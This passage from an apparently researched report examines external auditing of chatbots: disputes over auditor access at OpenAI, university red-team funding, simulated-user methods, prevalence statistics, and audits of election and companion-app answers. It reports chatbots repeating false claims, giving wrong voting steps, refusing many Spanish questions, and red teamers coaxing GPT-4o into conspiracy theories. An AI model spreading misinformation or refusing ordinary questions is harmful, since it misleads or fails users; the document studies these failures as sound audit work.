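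By early December Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access OpenAI had planned to give (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Talks were continuing. Whichever side is right about the original agreement, Apollo's freedom to publish matters much less if OpenAI can narrow what Apollo examines after the work has begun.

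### University researchers and individual experts

Microsoft took a different approach in July 2026 with its External Red Team Alliance, which includes 18 university research groups. One belongs to Emily Tseng at the University of Washington, who studies digital safety and how technologies enter people's relationships. The university received an unrestricted $25,000 gift for her research, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). Microsoft says it wants to support questions the researchers are already investigating, not direct them towards particular products or results.

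That gives an academic more freedom than a contract to test an unreleased model would. However, Pistorius describes closer collaboration with Microsoft's security staff, not a right to inspect its models. A company also gains some influence by choosing whom to fund, even if it sets no conditions, because a group may hope for another gift. The sum would pay for a modest audit but not several years of a researcher's salary.

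It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses its Red Teaming Network. OpenAI did not mention the network in its November 2025 post on external testing or its July 2026 post on GPT-Red, though it said in both that work with human red teamers continues. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked about tests before release, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes. This answer, in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), is weak evidence of a move away from individual testers, because the institute had asked for organizations. OpenAI also used a panel of individual experts to judge how much GPT-5 could help a novice with dangerous biological work.

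Still, a lone academic would struggle to do the embedded assessors' work, which requires weeks or months at OpenAI, often in a team. None of the four pilots has misinformation as its main subject. Automated attackers also make it less useful for a person to search by hand for another way past a safeguard. An expert can contribute more where answers are hard to judge, for example when a chatbot discusses a local election in a language that few of the company's staff speak.

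Such an expert has to choose between early access and freedom to publish. Testing before release can prevent harm, but the tester may never be able to describe the evidence publicly. Someone who wants to measure how often ordinary users receive misinformation loses little by waiting, because those users use the released product.

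## Auditing chatbots from outside, 2025 and 2026

Juneja's current project is about AI companion apps that people already use, so it doesn't depend on early access to a company's models. The US National Science Foundation is funding it with a $174,999 grant that runs from July 2025 to June 2027.

### The companion-app project

The National Science Foundation's award record for *Exploring the Dynamics and Quality of Interactions with AI Companion Applications* describes three phases. Juneja will first analyse social media data and interview users to build a taxonomy of how people interact with the apps, why they use them and what goes wrong. She will then audit the apps with simulated users, which are language models told to play people with given psychological and behavioural profiles. Finally, real users will help write design guidelines in workshops. She does not appear to have published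 any results yet.

The project changes her subject as well as the technology. Its abstract mentions the quality of conversations but not misinformation. An auditor can check a claim about vaccines against medical evidence, but has no comparable standard for judging a reply to a lonely person. The taxonomy could supply some of the labels, and the workshops could show which replies users themselves find harmful.

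Other researchers have already done work much like the first phase. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2026) describes a study of 35,390 conversation excerpts between 10,149 users and the companion app Replika, all collected from Reddit. The researchers sorted the app's harmful behaviour into six categories and 13 subtypes, and found some in nearly 30 per cent of the conversations. People tend to post conversations that struck them as unusual, so Reddit is better for identifying types of harm than for estimating how common they are in ordinary use. This is a good reason to follow a taxonomy with an audit.

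The choice of apps to audit will matter too. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes people who turn to general-purpose chatbots, rather than role-play apps, for companionship. An audit of only dedicated companion apps would miss them, as well as the subscribers who objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

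### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including how it manages risks and who is responsible for them. A model audit tests the language model before anyone builds products on it. An application audit examines whether a finished product's purpose is legal and ethical and how the product affects people. Governance auditors need access to staff and internal documents, and model auditors need access to the model and its training data. Application auditors often need only the product's inputs and outputs.

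Juneja's project is an application audit, since her simulated users will talk to the apps that customers use. OpenAI's embedded assessors do a mixture of model and governance auditing. Mökander and colleagues think application audits suit harms that arise between people and machines, because those harms depend heavily on the setting. A companion app may add a character, a memory and its own safety filters to a language model, so two apps built on the same model could treat a distressed user differently. But an outsider who finds a fault in an app often can't tell whether the app or the model caused it.

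Mökander and colleagues also want auditors and companies to work together at every layer. They call audits without privileged access "adversarial" and see them mainly as a way to expose harms. Juneja's audits of YouTube and Amazon were adversarial in this sense, and her grant abstract does not mention cooperation with the makers of companion apps.

Confusing a model with the product built on it can mislead people about an audit's result. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) describes a test that year in which experts rated half of the models' answers to voters' likely questions as inaccurate. The testers used the interfaces that companies provide for developers, which do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They audited the models, so the error rate may have been different in the products voters were using.

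### From search queries to conversations

Much of what Juneja learned about choosing search queries also applies to chatbots. She knows how to find false claims in circulation, and fact-checkers can supply others. But Juneja and Mitra could search Amazon for a phrase as short as "hpv vaccine", while a chatbot prompt may be a paragraph long and contain a false premise, a worried tone or an instruction to argue for one side. An auditor needs to test several wordings of each claim and should report the results for each wording separately, because users may have different aims. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism wants the truth, while someone who requests an essay arguing that they do may want propaganda.

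Simulated users are harder to control than sock-puppet accounts, which only have to search, click and watch. A simulated user also has to write, so the auditor brings in a second language model that has its own habits. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), an automated test of chatbots in mental health, the simulated users wrote polished replies several paragraphs long, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the simulated users to leave once they expected no more useful information, and many ended their conversations in apparent frustration. That may be more realistic, but it also affects the results, because a chatbot has less opportunity to make a mistake in a short conversation.

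One remedy is to audit the simulated user as well. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) does this in a separate evaluation that does not affect the assistant's score. It judges the assistant only on what the user has disclosed in the conversation. If a simulated user is supposed to be lonely but never mentions it, the assistant loses no marks for not responding to loneliness. The benchmark also records cases where the conversation stopped before the assistant could reply to a need.

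In chatbot audits, conversation history takes the place of watch history. On YouTube, Juneja and her colleagues could give several accounts the same history by playing the same 20 videos on each. In a conversation, the chatbot's answers influence what the user writes next, so two conversations with the same simulated user soon diverge. An auditor can script the user's lines in advance, which makes conversations easier to compare, but the user then ignores any question the chatbot asks. Letting the user improvise is more natural but gives the auditor somewhat less control. *VERA-MH* starts every conversation with a fresh copy of the language model that plays the user. This keeps the conversations independent, but a companion app's behaviour may depend on weeks of shared history.

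The score from the YouTube audits weights results by rank, so it cannot be applied to a single chatbot reply, which has no ranking. The audits' labels for supporting, opposing and neutral results are still useful, but an auditor needs another label for refusals. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of cases in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had in the meantime made the chatbots decline fewer prompts and given them access to the web. Auditors should therefore report the rates of falsehoods, corrections and refusals together, because a chatbot that refused every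 question would never repeat a falsehood but would also be of no use to anyone seeking information.

NewsGuard's figures also show how quickly an audit goes out of date. YouTube changes its algorithms too, but a chatbot can get a new model while keeping its name. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a study that put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models and collected over 16 million responses. The answers shifted noticeably with model updates and campaign events. Mökander and colleagues distinguish snapshot audits from continuous ones and argue that language models need some continuous auditing after release. Juneja's plan mentions a single audit phase, so it will produce a snapshot unless she repeats the tests.

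### Measuring a rate and finding a fault

In *Social Data Research Fellowship*, a description of her doctoral research, Juneja asked how to "empirically quantify the prevalence" of misinformation on platforms. Prevalence is harder to measure in chatbots, because their text is generated partly at random and the same prompt may produce a different answer each time. Platform results vary too, so she paired some Amazon accounts with identical ones, but a chatbot audit has to repeat each prompt many times.

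In a hypothetical audit, an auditor chooses 20 false claims and creates three simulated users, each of whom raises every claim in ten separate conversations. That makes 20 × 3 × 10 = 600 conversations. The chatbot endorses the false claim in 30 of them, a prevalence of 5 per cent. If the conversations were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 3.5 to 7 per cent.

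But they are not independent, because a chatbot that gets a claim wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of conversations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations about each claim and ρ (rho) measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Here m is 30. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 600 conversations carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 2 to 12 per cent. In the extreme case all 30 endorsements come from one claim that the chatbot gets wrong every time. The auditor then has one failure in 20 claims, and the interval runs from about 1 to 24 per cent.

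Adding more claims would therefore help much more than repeating the same ones. Even the wider intervals assume that the 20 claims are a random sample of some larger set, though auditors usually choose them deliberately. Comparisons between the simulated users are more reliable, because all three raise the same claims. If the chatbot endorses 5 of one user's 200 and 15 of another's, the choice of claims can't explain the difference, though chance still might.

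A red teamer may need only one endorsement from a chatbot to prove that a fault exists. If it comes on the fortieth attempt, that does not mean the chatbot fails one time in 40, because the red teamer changed tactics after each failure and stopped after succeeding. The same is true of the testers who got GPT-4o to produce conspiracy theories.

Red teaming is better at finding rare faults. If none of the auditor's 600 conversations had produced an endorsement, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, even if the conversations were independent. At that rate, a product with a million such conversations a day would endorse 5,000 false claims daily. A skilled red teamer might find the weakness in an afternoon, and an auditor could then measure how often ordinary users run into it.

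### Seven chatbots on how to vote

A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 resembled Juneja's platform audits. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to collect 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, so the questions reflect what people search for, though people may phrase things differently to a chatbot.

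In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9 per cent of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each of the seven products supplied an equal share of the answers, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. The error rate voters encountered depended on which chatbots they used, so the overall figure does not measure it.

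Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. If so, the fault was in both the model and the application that voters used. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

For voting questions in Spanish, 32 per cent of the responses were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. Refusals need their own label because a count of false statements alone would leave out much of what went wrong for Spanish speakers.

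The answers in this test cited about ten sources each, so auditors again had something like a page of search results to examine. When researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 per cent, while the share going to local news rose to 31 per cent. An auditor could label these sources the way Juneja labelled videos, but a reader may never open them. The attack questions covered only Democrats, so they can't show whether the chatbots treated the two parties alike.

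### What single replies miss

Companion apps pose a different problem, because a reply can be harmless by itself but part of a harmful pattern. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in about 47,000 turns of real people's conversations. Users of Replika and Character.AI, where people talk to characters that they or others have created, donated 145 usable transcripts. Another 386 transcripts came from an experiment in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks.

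The researchers sorted users' messages into five categories, including distress with an outside cause, inner distress and requests for help. They sorted the replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. Then they applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a behaviour. The method estimates how each type of reply affects what the user says next, and gives each type a long-run value Q*(s, a), where s is the user's state and a the type of reply. The probability of a reply is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), so higher-valued replies are more likely. Chu and colleagues call these probabilities the chatbot's response policy.

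When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give practical advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. But GPT-4.1's users were taking part in an experiment, while users of the other two had chosen which conversations to donate, so the differences may not be due to the chatbots alone.

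The change over time is more informative because it concerns one chatbot and one group of people. The probability that GPT-4.1 would answer inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Replies that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or pushed back became more common, but only 8 per cent of these replies pushed back. The mix of message categories did not change detectably over the four weeks, though what people disclosed within each category may have. A test that sends a chatbot a single message about a crisis could not detect this change in its replies.

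Chu and colleagues say that "shallow behavioral audits" cannot detect such policies. That is true of tests with fixed, single prompts, but their own checks suggest that inverse reinforcement learning contributed less than the data. On conversations held back for testing, counting how often each reply followed each type of message predicted the chatbots' behaviour almost as well overall as inverse reinforcement learning, which did better mainly in rare, sensitive situations. An auditor with long conversations and good labels could find much of the same pattern by counting.

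The labels are the weaker part. Google's Gemini 3 Flash assigned them, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers about as closely as theirs matched each other. However, it missed about two-thirds of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or made a referral, so these were more common than the results show.

The study and Juneja's planned audit have opposite strengths, as do crowd-sourced audits and sock puppets. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with high depression, anxiety and loneliness scores when they described distress with an outside cause. They treat this as exploratory, partly because some groups were small. People with high scores may also have written different messages from other participants. Simulated users could send matching messages and differ only in the background they had disclosed earlier, which would isolate the effect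 of that background. But simulated users can't show whether a real person would feel better or worse after four weeks.

### Juneja's public statements on AI

Juneja describes her current research as part of responsible AI. She says she looks for bias in algorithms and works on designs that people can trust, understand and control. She also mentions her red-teaming for OpenAI, but does not say what OpenAI should disclose or how much access outside testers should have. None of her known public statements concerns the accountability of language models or the companies that make them.

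In July 2024, while OpenAI was preparing its report on GPT-4o, Khan (2024) quoted Juneja in an article on false cancer cures on YouTube, published by the fact-checking site Logically Facts. Juneja said that misinformation can be too subtle for algorithms to detect accurately, but that platforms had built very good systems for spam and vaccine misinformation, so "detecting and removing such videos is not impossible". She recommended ranking authoritative sources higher and adding information panels with links to bodies such as the World Health Organization. She did not extend these proposals to chatbots.

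The grant abstract comes closest to discussing regulation. According to its full text on FindGrants, a site that lists research funding, the findings on companion apps will "inform regulatory frameworks". The abstract does not name any law or regulator, or suggest what the rules should require.
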